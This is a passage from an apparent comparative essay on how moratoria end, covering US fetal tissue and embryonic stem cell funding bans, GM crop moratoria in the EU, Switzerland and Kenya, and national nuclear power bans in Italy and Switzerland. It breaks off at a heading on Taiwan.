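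Support from conservatives like Thurmond may have done more to make the end of the ban last than to bring it about. Clinton's successor could have quickly reversed a presidential memorandum. The 1993 act, which the Senate had passed by 93 to 4 in February, made the authority to fund transplants law, with consent rules much like those the 1988 panel had proposed. It also barred the health secretary from withholding money on ethical grounds from research that had passed scientific and ethical review, unless an ethics advisory board recommended it. Without the conservatives, the majority for these provisions would have been smaller and more partisan.

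### What the transplants did for patients

During the 1993 debate, Dan Glickman, a Kansas Democrat, predicted that fetal tissue research would probably bring a cure for diabetes "sooner rather than later". Watanabe reported in *With Five-Year Ban On Fetal Tissue Studies Lifted* that researchers applied for grants within days of Clinton's order and that NIH was preparing to fund its first transplant studies since 1988. A 1995 newspaper editorial, preserved in the Congressional Record on govinfo, celebrated the first proof that grafted cells could survive and function in a patient's brain, but described the other results so far as uneven and often discouraging.

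Two trials then compared the treatment with sham surgery, in which surgeons drilled into the skull but implanted nothing. Neither the patients nor the doctors who assessed them knew who had received cells. These controls matter in Parkinson's disease because patients often improve for a while after any dramatic treatment.

Curt Freed and colleagues published the first sham-controlled trial of fetal tissue transplants for Parkinson's disease in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2001. They enrolled 40 patients with severe disease and gave half of them transplants and the other half sham surgery. The main measure was how patients rated their own condition after a year, and the transplant group did no better than the sham group. Transplant patients aged 60 or younger did improve on standard tests of movement before their morning medication, but older patients did not. Brain scans showed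 that the grafts had grown in 17 of the 20 transplant patients, so grafts could grow without helping patients much. About 15% of the people who received transplants later developed involuntary movements that persisted even after doctors reduced or stopped their drugs.

In a study published in 2003, Warren Olanow and colleagues followed 34 patients for two years. In 23 of them, they transplanted tissue from either one or four fetuses into each side of the brain. Overall, the transplants had no significant effect on movement, although patients with milder disease seemed to benefit. Thirteen of the 23 developed involuntary movements while off their medication.

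These results largely ended the American transplant programme. By 2019 NIH was funding no therapeutic transplants of fetal tissue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New Limitations on Federal Research Using Human Fetal Tissue*. The witnesses of 1991 and 1992 were right that the research deserved a trial, but their hopes for this treatment were mostly wrong. The *Human Life Review* had called the promise of relief "unsubstantiated", which was fair, although better evidence would not have changed its position. The moratorium had delayed the trials that showed how little the transplants helped.

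Research on transplanting dopamine cells into people with Parkinson's disease continued. In 2025 a North American team reported on twelve patients who had received cells grown from embryonic stem cells, and a team in Kyoto reported on seven whose cells came from reprogrammed adult cells. Both studies were small and mainly tested safety.

### The limits on embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can turn into almost any kind of cell and multiply indefinitely in a dish. James Thomson's team in Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998. The team used private money because, since 1996, Congress had attached a rider to the annual health budget forbidding federal funding for research that destroys embryos. Government lawyers decided that the rider allowed funding for work on the cells as long as someone else had paid to extract them. Clinton's officials wrote guidelines on that basis, but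 he left office before NIH had made any grants.

Patients campaigned for funding before George W. Bush had settled his stem cell policy. Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, and Mary Tyler Moore, who had diabetes, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2000, as the Women's Congressional Policy Institute recorded. In July 2001 the U.S. House of Representatives (2001) heard from Mollie Singer of the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation and Joan Samuelson, who ran the Parkinson's Action Network. Opponents had learned from these tactics, and the same hearing featured couples who had adopted other people's frozen embryos and brought the resulting children with them.

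On 9 August 2001 Bush announced that federal money could support research only on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. This policy was looser than the position he had campaigned on, and patients may have been part of the reason. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) reports that until the policy ended on 9 March 2009, researchers could get no federal funds for cells extracted after the announcement and only limited funds for some of the earlier ones.

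A bill to widen the funding passed with 238 votes in the House and 63 in the Senate. Hatch, a Republican senator who had tried to narrow the fetal tissue bill in 1992, recalled a 2001 visit from Cody Anderson, a Utah boy whose family had a history of diabetes. In a speech reproduced in Vote Smart's *Fetus Farming Prohibition Act of 2006*, he called the visit one of the reasons he had become involved with stem cells. Evidence that salient testimony influences politicians is rarely more direct, though politicians like to credit constituents and Hatch gave other reasons too. Bill Frist, the Republican majority leader and a former heart surgeon, had accepted Bush's policy in 2001 but broke with it in 2005, mainly because far fewer usable cell lines existed than Bush had expected.

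Bush vetoed the bill in July 2006, the first veto of his presidency. The House fell 51 votes short of overriding the veto. He vetoed a similar bill in June 2007.

By then scientists were finding a technical way around the dispute. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto had turned mouse skin cells into something very like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. In November 2007 his team and Thomson's both did the same with human cells. Making these induced pluripotent stem cells required no embryo, so opponents of embryo research could support them as an alternative that patients might also accept. Many scientists replied that they still needed embryonic cells for comparison.

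New evidence or a substitute was most likely to settle the dispute at this point, but neither did. Barack Obama repealed the limits on funding embryonic stem cell research seven weeks after taking office, as he had promised during the campaign. The budget rider stayed in force, and in 2010 a judge briefly stopped the funding because he thought it violated the rider, but higher courts disagreed.

### Reinstatement since 2019

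In June 2019 the Trump administration stopped NIH's own laboratories from doing research with fetal tissue from elective abortions and added new requirements for outside scientists who wanted to use it. One was review by an ethics advisory board, which Congress had included in the 1993 act to protect such research from political vetoes. Officials filled the board with opponents of abortion, and in 2020 it rejected almost every proposal that scientific reviewers had already approved, as Scientific American reported. The board had gone from protecting the research to obstructing it without any change in the law, which is a clear example of institutional drift.

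The Biden administration removed the restrictions in 2021. In January 2026, during Trump's second term, NIH went further than in 2019 and ended support for all research that uses tissue from elective abortions, though scientists may still use cell lines made from fetal cells years ago. NIH had funded only 77 projects with fetal tissue in 2024, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research* (2026). An October 2026 memorandum extended the ban to research that the Department of War supports, according to Ertelt's *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research* (2026), published on an anti-abortion news site.

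Bhattacharya, who made the January decision as NIH director, justified it in *NIH Announces Shift Away from Human Fetal Tissue Research* by citing declining use of the tissue and a growing choice of alternatives. This argument has some merit, since induced pluripotent cells and lab-grown miniature organs have improved a great deal. But one researcher told *Scientific American* that the number of projects had fallen because of the earlier restrictions. Bhattacharya also told The Daily Signal, in *The Real Reasons Why NIH Is Ending the Use of Aborted Baby Bodies for Research*, that NIH should spend its money on work that most people find ethically acceptable, which is close to the argument Bush made in 1992.

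NIH may ban funding for embryonic stem cell research next. The day after the fetal tissue notice, it paused new submissions to its registry of cell lines eligible for federal funding, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026). The agency also said it would ask the public whether newer methods could replace the cells.

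| Date | Change in federal funding | President |
|---|---|---|
| March 1988 | Moratorium on fetal tissue transplants | Reagan (Republican) |
| January 1993 | Moratorium lifted | Clinton (Democrat) |
| August 2001 | Limits on embryonic stem cells | G. W. Bush (Republican) |
| March 2009 | Limits lifted | Obama (Democrat) |
| June 2019 | Restrictions on fetal tissue | Trump (Republican) |
| 2021 | Restrictions lifted | Biden (Democrat) |
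| January 2026 | NIH support for fetal tissue research ended | Trump (Republican) |

The president's party explains the direction of all seven changes. Patient groups lobbied throughout and were larger and better organised in 2019 than in 1988. The Michael J. Fox Foundation (2019) joined a coalition against that year's restrictions, but they still took effect.

The 1993 statute is an exception to the pattern, because no later president has overturned it. *The CuRe Trial*, an article on a treatment for spina bifida before birth, explains that the 2026 ban exempts transplants for therapy because that law protects them. So the research that the Waldens and their allies fought for is still eligible for federal money, although hardly anyone now wants to do it.

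### An ageing population and its patient groups

Parkinson's and Alzheimer's diseases mostly affect older people, so an ageing country should have more patients and more worried relatives. It also faces higher medical bills, which gives patient groups an argument for research that is unrelated to abortion. The Alliance for Aging Research made that argument to the Senate Special Committee on Aging in a 1995 hearing on research (*S. Hrg. 104-230*), under a headline that called such work "critical" to curbing health costs. Samuelson's Parkinson's group submitted testimony to the same hearing, and she later testified to the House in 2001 and to the Senate in the same Congress.

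However, the dates do not fit ageing as a main cause. The share of Americans aged 65 or over was about 12.5% in the 1990 census and 12.4% in the 2000 census, so the population was not ageing by this measure while the patient movement grew. The share then rose from 13% in 2010 to almost 17% in 2020, and the restrictions came back during those years. Many of the most effective witnesses were also not old. Juvenile diabetes starts in childhood, Fox learned he had Parkinson's at 29, and the Waldens spoke for a baby.

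Organisation probably mattered more than age. Groups like Samuelson's could send a prepared witness to every hearing and keep the issue alive between elections, while an older electorate may have made legislators a little more willing to listen. Germany's example suggests that age has a limited effect. Its population is considerably older than America's, yet a 1990 law still makes it a crime to extract stem cells from embryos, and scientists may import only lines created before May 2007. Parliament has moved that cut-off date once, in 2008, after researchers complained that the older lines were no longer good enough.

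## Moratoria on genetically modified crops in the EU, Kenya and Switzerland

The rules that followed Asilomar at first kept engineered organisms out of the open environment, but by 1997 North American farmers were planting GM crops on millions of hectares. Most of these crops either tolerated a weedkiller, so farmers could spray a whole field without killing the crop, or used a gene from a soil bacterium to make a protein that kills certain insects. The second kind are called Bt crops.

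The EU stopped approving GM crops in 1998, Swiss voters barred farmers from growing them in 2005, and Kenya banned both growing and importing them in 2012. All three had access to much the same science, most of it reassuring. In 2010, for example, the European Commission reviewed more than 130 EU-funded research projects and concluded that GM organisms are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. Yet the outcomes differed. The EU resumed approvals in 2004, Switzerland has extended its moratorium five times, and Kenya's government lifted its ban in 2022, but judges kept it in force.

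### How the EU stopped approvals without a law

Under a 1990 directive, a company that wanted to sell a GM crop in the EU applied to one member state. If another government objected, all the governments voted, and approval required a large weighted majority. If ministers could not agree either way, the directive left the European Commission, the EU's executive, to adopt the approval itself.

The Commission did this in January 1997 for a Bt maize from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, which only France, of the fifteen governments, had supported. Public trust in food regulators was already low. Ten months earlier, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that people were probably catching a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE. The European Parliament condemned the maize decision, and Austria and Luxembourg banned the crop.

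The European Commission approved no new GM products after October 1998. In June 1999, twelve governments announced that they would hold up further approvals. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg wanted the EU to first write rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The other seven asked companies to demonstrate that their products did no harm. The twelve never changed the directive, and the Commission could still approve crops when governments deadlocked, but it stopped sending applications to a vote.

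### The restart and the trade case

The five governments had set a condition that legislators could meet without waiting for scientists. The EU adopted the rules in September 2003. Food would need a label if GM material made up more than 0.9% of any ingredient, and firms would have to record the supplier and buyer of each GM product. The rules took effect in April 2004, and on 19 May the Commission approved a Bt sweetcorn from Syngenta, which had inherited Ciba-Geigy's seed business.

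On paper, the moratorium ended when its stated condition was met. But when ministers voted on the sweetcorn that April, only Italy, of the five governments that had set the condition, voted in favour. The other four voted against. The ministers were as deadlocked as before, and the sweetcorn was approved because the Commission was again willing to use its power to approve it.

A trade dispute helps to explain why. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003, and American farmers estimated that they were losing about $300 million a year in maize sales. In September 2006 the WTO panel reported that the EU had operated a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, which had caused "undue delay" in handling applications. It also ruled against nine bans that six member states had placed on crops the EU had already approved,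 because the bans were not based on risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM food is safe.

The ruling came more than two years after the sweetcorn approval, so it cannot have ended the moratorium, but the threat of a ruling probably helped end it. Commissioners had argued well before the complaint that the moratorium had no legal basis, and the complaint made it harder to keep tolerating it. The labelling rules let them offer a hostile public something in return for restarting approvals. It is hard to say whether the complaint or the rules mattered more, because the Commission had proposed the rules in 2001, two years before the complaint, and might have restarted approvals because of them even without it.

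The panel also rejected the argument that regulators could delay every application while they waited for better legislation. The five governments had asked for exactly this condition, which worked well politically but proved weak in trade law.

Trade law has had less effect in Switzerland and Kenya. Switzerland forbids GM cultivation but allows imports of approved GM food, so foreign exporters have little reason to complain. Kenya's ban does stop imports, and the US Department of Agriculture still lists it among the barriers to American exports (Gitonga 2026, *FAIRS Country Report Annual*). No exporting country has taken Kenya to the WTO over the ban, most likely because the Kenyan market is small and most American maize is yellow, while Kenyans eat white maize.

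### Cultivation in Europe after 2004

Approvals for import became routine. By April 2015 the EU had authorised 58 GM organisms for food or feed, nearly always after national governments had failed to agree. European livestock farmers depend on imported soy, most of it from countries where GM varieties dominate. When ports turned away American soy in 2009 because it contained traces of unapproved GM maize, feed importers lobbied for looser rules, and in 2011 the EU began to tolerate up to 0.1% of such material in feed.

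The EU still approved few crops for cultivation. Farmers could plant MON810, a Bt maize that the EU had approved in 1998, before the moratorium began. In 2010 the Commission approved a potato that produces starch for industry, but the manufacturer abandoned it in Europe two years later. Pioneer, an American seed company, had applied in 2001 to sell a Bt maize called 1507 for cultivation. In February 2014 nineteen governments opposed it and five supported it, but the votes were weighted, so the result was a deadlock. The law then required the Commission to approve the maize, but it never did.

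The EU settled the dispute in March 2015 by letting each member state ban the growing of a GM crop that EU scientists considered safe, on grounds such as land use, farm policy or the economic effect on its farmers. By October, seventeen countries and parts of two others had opted out. In recent years only Spain and Portugal have grown GM maize on any scale.

The opt-out meant that governments no longer had to argue about risk. France and Austria had lost at the WTO because they defended their bans as safety measures without the science to support them. Now they could simply say that they did not want the crops. The opt-out also removed companies' reason to keep applying, since approval would open only a few markets. This comparison counts the EU moratorium as lifted in 2004, but little changed for farmers outside Spain and Portugal.

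### Two decisions on evidence in 2012

In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and his colleagues published a study of rats fed NK603, a weedkiller-tolerant maize, for two years. They reported more tumours and earlier deaths than in the control group, and released photographs of rats with very large growths. Kenya's cabinet banned GM crops and GM food imports on 8 November, mainly because of the study.

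The study could not support its conclusion. Séralini's team divided 200 rats into twenty groups of ten, and only two groups, one of each sex, were controls. International guidelines for cancer studies call for at least fifty animals of each sex per group. The team used Sprague-Dawley rats, most of which develop tumours within two years whatever they eat, so a few extra tumours in a group of ten could easily be due to chance. Rats that ate more of the maize did not consistently do worse, and some treated males outlived the controls.

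The European Food Safety Authority had judged the work inadequate in October, a month before the Kenyan ban. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor found no fraud but considered the results inconclusive. Séralini refused to withdraw it and republished it elsewhere in 2014. An EU-funded team then repeated the two-year experiment with fifty rats of each sex per group and reported in 2018 that the maize had done no harm.

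None of this ended Kenya's ban. It was supposed to last until the science on human health had been reviewed, according to the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (Kenya Law, 2025). The health minister appointed a task force under Professor Kihumbu Thairu, which delivered its report in 2014, but the government has never published it. Kenya also had a 2009 law and a regulator, the National Biosafety Authority, for assessing GM products one by one, so the cabinet had imposed a general ban on products its own regulator was meant to assess individually. The ban had no end date, and keeping it required no vote or signature.

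Switzerland had far better evidence at the time. After the 2005 vote, the government commissioned a national research programme, NRP 59, on the benefits and risks of releasing GM plants. It spent about 12 million francs on some thirty projects, including field trials of GM wheat, and its researchers also reviewed more than a thousand earlier studies. In August 2012 they reported finding no harm to health or the environment specific to genetic modification. That December, parliament extended the moratorium by four years.

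Within four months, Kenya imposed a ban on the basis of a bad study, and Switzerland extended its ban despite a good research programme of its own. The difference in quality seems to have mattered very little. In Kenya the study frightened people, and the retraction a year later reassured hardly anyone, partly because it had no photographs to match the study's. Swiss legislators mostly did not dispute the programme's findings on safety. They gave other reasons for the extension, including one from NRP 59 itself, whose economists had calculated that the GM crops then on sale would earn Swiss farmers little or nothing extra.

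### Switzerland's five extensions

On 27 November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters, with a majority in every canton, accepted a popular initiative to ban GM plants and animals from farming for five years, against the advice of the government and parliament. Research was exempt, but in 2008 masked activists destroyed part of the GM wheat trial near Zurich. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues later calculated that for every euro spent on research, the trials had cost another 78 cents in security.

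| Decision | Moratorium runs to | Main reason for extending it |
|---|---|---|
| Popular vote, 2005 | November 2010 | |
| Parliament, 2010 | November 2013 | Wait for the results of NRP 59 |
| Parliament, 2012 | End of 2017 | Weigh those results and write rules for growing GM and other crops side by side |
| Parliament, 2017 | End of 2021 | No agreed rules, and little demand from farmers |
| Parliament, 2022 | End of 2025 | Decide how to treat gene-edited plants |
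| Parliament, 2025 | End of 2030 | Finish the law on gene-edited plants |

If parliament had done nothing in any of these years, the moratorium would have lapsed, and companies could have applied to sell GM seed under a 2003 law. Expiry dates are often recommended because they force a decision. In Switzerland, parliament decided to extend the moratorium all five times.

Switzerland kept extending its moratorium partly because each extension created the reason for the next. During the moratorium, nobody urgently needed rules on how far apart GM and ordinary fields should be, and without those rules it seemed reckless to let the moratorium lapse. The government proposed rules, with special zones for GM crops, but parliament rejected them in 2017 and renewed the moratorium. The question also moved from scientists to farmers. By then the main farmers' union supported the ban and marketed Swiss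 produce, which already costs more than foreign food, as "GM-free".

Extending the moratorium also cost Switzerland little money. The country is rich, protects its farmers with high tariffs and imports much of its food. Growing a few thousand hectares of insect-resistant maize would not noticeably change food prices. No company pressed hard for access to such a small market. Opponents of an extension could have forced a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures, but none did. Voters approved a five-year moratorium in 2005, and by 2030 it will have lasted twenty-five years without another popular vote.

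### Drought and the courts in Kenya

In Kenya, by contrast, maize is the staple food. Court submissions in Milling MEA's *Kenyan scientists defend voluntary adoption of Bt maize* say that stem borers, the caterpillars that Bt maize is designed to kill, destroy more than 400,000 tonnes of maize a year. The ban therefore kept farmers from growing a crop that could have reduced those losses. The government began to loosen the ban before it ended. In 2019 the cabinet allowed farmers to grow Bt cotton. In June 2022, with the war in Ukraine disrupting supplies, the treasury let at least ten manufacturers import 28 million kilograms of GM cottonseed for animal feed, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Kenya gives okay for farmers to import GMO cotton seed* (2022).

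William Ruto became president that September, during the worst drought in forty years. Three weeks later, on 3 October, his cabinet lifted the ban and authorised white GM maize. Officials cited the recommendations of the Thairu task force. The government did use the scientific review that the ban had called for, but eight years late and to justify something it wanted to do for other reasons. Food shortage made the decision urgent, but the election of a president who already favoured it probably mattered too. In 2015, as deputy president, Ruto had promised to end the ban, and his predecessor had governed through earlier droughts without lifting it.

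The government had ended the ban in a day, without publishing the report or consulting the public, which left the decision open to challenge. Paul Mwangi, a lawyer who had represented the opposition leader Raila Odinga, went to court within ten days. The Kenya Peasants League (a farmers' group) and the Law Society of Kenya followed. In December the High Court suspended the government's decision until it could hear expert witnesses. The attorney general argued that the suspension had no scientific basis, but in March 2023 appeal judges refused to undo it (Olage 2023, *Court of Appeal Upholds Ban on GMOs Importation*).

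The case then became tangled in a question of which court should hear it:

- In June 2023 a High Court judge refused to join the Law Society's petition to the others, because they asked for different things and belonged in different courts.
- That October the Environment and Land Court ruled on the Law Society's petition and found Kenya's system for regulating GM products sound. It also held that the 2022 announcement was a statement of policy and did not have to meet the requirements for legislation, according to Kenya Law (2023).
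- In November 2024 another High Court judge threw out the remaining petitions on the ground that the environment court had already decided the matter, which ended the suspension.
- On 7 March 2025 the Court of Appeal froze everything again. It saw a serious question in whether one judge could treat the cases as identical after another had ruled that they were distinct.

No expert had yet testified in the High Court about whether the crops were safe. The appeal judges justified the freeze by the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm is a reason to hold back. Their main argument was that GM crops reproduce and cross with other varieties, so a country that lets them in may be unable to get them out, whereas it can always approve them later. The government's side had not contested this.

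The argument is strong for planting but much weaker for food. Milled maize cannot cross with other plants, and Kenya could have required milling at the port. The judges accepted that biotechnology might ease food shortages, so they ordered a quick hearing and expected a delay of only "a couple of months". Fifteen months later, Kenya was still enforcing its ban on GM imports, according to Gitonga's June 2026 report.

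By then the government was complaining mainly about the courts. On a Government Advertising Agency page, Mutahi Kagwe, the agriculture minister, blamed "unending litigations". One estimate, in Citizen Digital's *Kenya loses Ksh.20B in five years over delayed adoption of GMO crops*, put the cost of late adoption at 20 billion shillings. A separate case in Kisumu challenges the regulator's 2025 approval of MON 89034, a Bt maize. Justice Joe Omido, who had earlier issued an interim order against such approvals, heard final arguments in June 2026 and asked for written submissions by July before preparing his judgment, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Court hears final arguments in GMO maize case*. Cotton was still the only GM crop that Kenyan farmers could grow commercially, a legal officer at the regulator said that month in The Star's *No GMO will enter Kenya without approval, Government assures*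 (2026).

Meanwhile, pressure to lift the ban has returned. After another drought, Kenya may need to import about two million tonnes of maize, half its annual consumption. South Africa has plenty of white maize, but most South African maize is GM. In September 2026 the South African economist Wandile Sihlobo argued that Kenya should lift the ban (*Drought-Hit Kenya Should Lift Ban On GMO Maize Imports*, allAfrica, 2026). He works for an agribusiness association whose members would gain from the sales, though his figures come largely from US government data. Kenya holds a general election in 2027, and maize policy is already part of the campaign, so the government has reasons both to bring prices down and to avoid a fight over GM food.

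Kenya is the only one of the three jurisdictions that has faced real hunger, and the only one whose government tried to end its moratorium outright. The cabinet acted quickly because food was scarce, but scarcity did not sway the judges, who were considering whether the cabinet had followed a proper procedure. Publishing a task force report and holding a few months of public hearings in 2015 might have taken the government little effort and left its opponents with a much weaker case.

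### Gene editing and the limits of the old rules

Since about 2012, scientists have been able to change a plant's own genes at a chosen spot, mostly with a tool called CRISPR, without leaving DNA from another species. This raised the question of whether the existing moratoria covered such plants. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that they were GM organisms, which made them subject to rules under which the EU had approved hardly any crops for cultivation.

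The European Commission proposed a separate law for edited plants in 2023, and the Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2025. Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, the new rules apply from 17 July 2028, and until then edited plants remain under the GM rules.

The law gives a simplified procedure to edited plants equivalent to what conventional breeding could produce and keeps the rest under the GM rules, with some adjustments. Organic farmers may not use either group. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, who favour the technology, list this ban among the reform's remaining limits in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, along with the lack of a similar route for edited animals and microbes. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026), companies can patent edited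 plants, though not traits that occur in nature, and farmers keep the right to save and replant seed.

Supporters in Parliament defended the law on grounds of competitiveness and food security, and farm organisations called it a "landmark decision", as quoted in Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. Critics argued in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Their complaint has some force, because food labels were a condition of ending the 1999 moratorium and restarting approvals in 2004, while the new law requires a label on the seed but not on the food for the simplified group.

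Kenya's regulator took a similar step more simply, through a technical ruling. In May 2026 it decided that bananas edited to resist a bacterial disease were not GM organisms because they contain no foreign genetic material, which cleared the way for field trials. CGIAR's *Kenya Clears Path for Field Trials of Gene-Edited Banana* (2026) calls the decision a landmark. A cabinet decision and more than three years of litigation had not done the same for maize. In Switzerland, the government published a draft law in April 2025 that would let companies apply to sell gene-edited plants that contain no foreign genes, while the moratorium on other GM crops continues to 2030.

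In each place, officials are narrowing the moratorium by changing what counts as a GM crop. They can then allow gene-edited crops without asking voters or judges to change their minds about older GM crops, and farm ministers can avoid an argument over Bt maize that they have mostly lost. As a result, the growing evidence on the older crops, which now includes three decades of commercial harvests, has had only a secondary role. The argument that the new plants resemble ordinary ones persuaded legislators, few of whom asked whether the older ones had been dangerous.

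## National bans on nuclear power and their repeal

Governments that wanted to bring back nuclear power have usually needed the approval of parliament or voters, whereas officials loosened the rules on GM crops partly by changing the definition of a GM crop. Between May 2025 and November 2026, the Belgian, Swiss and Italian parliaments voted to end their countries' bans or phase-outs, and Taiwan's voters rejected theirs. Electricity had become more expensive and more urgently needed by then, without any noticeable improvement in reactor safety.

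A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and the fragments keep producing heat for years after the reaction stops. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. Three accidents explain the timing of most events in this history: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011).

### How accidents led to bans

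At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and reduced the cooling water. About half the core melted, but people living nearby received, on average, less radiation than from a chest X-ray. Sweden's governing and opposition parties had been arguing about nuclear power for years, and within days of the accident they agreed to hold a referendum. Swedes voted in March 1980 on three options, all of which led to an eventual phase-out. Parliament then set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor.

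Several American states restricted new plants around this time, although California had done so in 1976, before the accident. Their laws typically barred construction until the federal government had a proven way to dispose of spent fuel permanently. The government still has no permanent repository, but Wisconsin and West Virginia dropped the condition anyway when they repealed their laws in 2016 and 2022, and Illinois dropped it for small reactors in 2023.

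In 1986 a power surge destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl, and the fallout spread across Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power the next year. In 1990 the Swiss approved a ten-year moratorium on new plants but declined to close the ones they had.

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup generators at Fukushima, and three reactors melted down. Within days, Germany's government ordered the country's seven oldest reactors offline, and in June parliament voted to close every German reactor by the end of 2022. Two months after the accident, the Swiss government and parliament chose to give up nuclear power.

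Accidents were often only the trigger for a ban. Germany passed a phase-out law in 2002, before Fukushima, under a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. Belgium passed one in 2003, with Greens in government and no recent accident. France, which depended on nuclear power much more than either, passed no ban after Chernobyl or Fukushima. Accidents led to bans where a well-organised opposition was already close to power, or where the public could force a vote on the issue.

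### Gas prices and the evidence on safety

Most European electricity markets use the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant needed sets the price for all of them. That plant usually burns gas. Gas cost roughly €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 and briefly more than €300 in August 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and cut its gas deliveries. A typical gas plant needs about two units of gas to make one of electricity, so its fuel cost per megawatt-hour of electricity rose from about €40 to more than €600. Nuclear plants' costs stayed much the same while their electricity became worth many times more, and they used no Russian gas.

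Climate targets had been gradually strengthening the case for nuclear power since before the war. A country that has promised net-zero emissions by 2050 needs to replace its coal and gas plants and also generate more electricity for electric cars and heat pumps. Data centres have added to the demand for electricity, especially in Taiwan.

The evidence on safety improved after Fukushima. In 2014 the UN's scientific committee on radiation said it expected no discernible rise in cancer rates from the accident, and in 2021 it reported no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation. But Swiss voters still banned new plants in 2017. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also gave people a new reason to worry, since Russian troops occupied Europe's largest nuclear plant, at Zaporizhzhia. If safety evidence had driven opinion, support should have risen before 2022 and then stalled,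 but in many countries it rose fastest around 2022.

Japan's shutdown came closer to ending for safety reasons. The country had no reactors running for almost two years from September 2013. A new regulator wrote stricter standards, and utilities could restart a reactor once it met them and local authorities agreed. The first restarted in August 2015, and more than a dozen have followed. Even in Japan, the government wanted the restarts largely because of the cost of imported fuel.

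### Italy

In November 1987, Italians voted on several questions, the most important of which was whether to abolish the state's power to choose a reactor site when local authorities could not agree on one. About 80% voted to abolish it. No question asked whether the country should have nuclear power, but politicians treated the result as a verdict on the whole industry, and Italy closed its last two plants in 1990.

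Silvio Berlusconi's government set out to build new reactors in Italy in 2009, soon after oil prices reached a record. It had agreed a partnership with France when the tsunami struck Fukushima. Opponents had already secured a referendum for June 2011, so the government announced a moratorium of at least a year. Berlusconi intended the moratorium to save the programme. He explained in April that a vote so soon after the accident would rule out nuclear power for a long time, and that a pause would let public opinion calm down.

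The vote went ahead anyway, and 94% of voters rejected new reactors. An Italian referendum is valid only if more than half of the electorate takes part, and none had met that threshold since 1995. Turnout this time was about 55%. The same ballot included a question on a law that let Berlusconi postpone his own trials, which gave his opponents another reason to vote.

Fifteen years later, parliament lifted the ban without asking the voters again. The lower house passed Giorgia Meloni's bill in June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate approved it on 23 September by 81 to 51, with seven abstentions. The environment minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, told senators that volatile energy markets, geopolitical tension and climate goals had changed the debate, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026). His government also expects homes, transport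 and data centres to use more electricity.

On safety, he mostly argued that the technology is different. "Nuclear power is not a return to the past," he said. The government wants small modular reactors, which factories would partly build and which supporters say could be safer. This resembles the argument for gene-edited crops, because it doesn't ask voters to change their minds about the nuclear plants they rejected. But ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) notes that no such project has yet proved itself commercially at scale in Europe. There can't be much evidence about how safely these reactors run, so his argument relies on a promise of better technology, much like the plan at Asilomar to use weakened bacteria.

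Right-wing coalitions made both of Italy's attempts to return to nuclear power, each after energy prices jumped. The price shock of 2022 probably explains why the second attempt met less resistance, and Meloni's majority explains its timing. Opponents could still campaign for a third referendum, most likely once the government names a site.

### Switzerland

The nuclear moratorium that Swiss voters approved in 1990 expired in 2000. In 2003 opponents of nuclear power asked voters for another ten years, and 58% voted no. By contrast, parliament has extended the Swiss moratorium on GM crops five times. Nuclear plants were already supplying around 40% of the country's electricity, and their owners, employees and customers all had something to lose, whereas nobody in Switzerland was growing GM crops.

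In 2008, Swiss power companies applied to build new nuclear plants, but the energy minister, Doris Leuthard, suspended the licensing procedures days after the Fukushima accident in 2011. In May 2017, 58% of voters approved a broad energy law that banned new plants but let existing reactors run for as long as they were safe. The law took effect in 2018.

A campaign called "Stop the Blackout" then proposed a constitutional amendment to allow every climate-friendly way of producing electricity. The government responded with a counter-proposal, an ordinary law that would remove the ban on new plants. It cited the 2050 climate target, the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and Switzerland's reliance on imported electricity in winter, as Blackburn reported in *Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction of new nuclear plants*.

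Switzerland's lower house nearly stopped the bill in June 2026, when it voted 100 to 97 to send it back to the government. The upper house rejected the delay the next day, according to Bulleri's *Nationalrat wieder am Zug*. Three days after its first vote, the lower house approved the bill by 108 votes to 87, World Radio Switzerland reported. The underlying pressures could hardly have changed in that time, which suggests that even after years of pressure, a few members changing sides or turning up can decide whether a moratorium ends this year or later.

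A coalition led by the Greens and Social Democrats collected more than 131,800 signatures against the law, of which it needed 50,000, and voters will decide on 28 February 2027. If they accept the law, they will reverse a ban that the same electorate imposed less than ten years earlier.

Polling suggests a close vote. In March and April 2026, gfs.bern surveyed 1,015 voters for the association of Swiss electricity companies, which supports the law. Half were clearly or somewhat in favour of the counter-proposal and 44% were against, according to SRF's *Atomkraft*. Secure supply was the top priority for 45%, ahead of the climate and prices. Urs Bieri, a political scientist at gfs.bern, said that people doubted whether renewable energy would be enough and still worried about nuclear safety. Many voters now seem to weigh the worry that led to the ban against the risk of electricity shortages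 in winter.

### Taiwan

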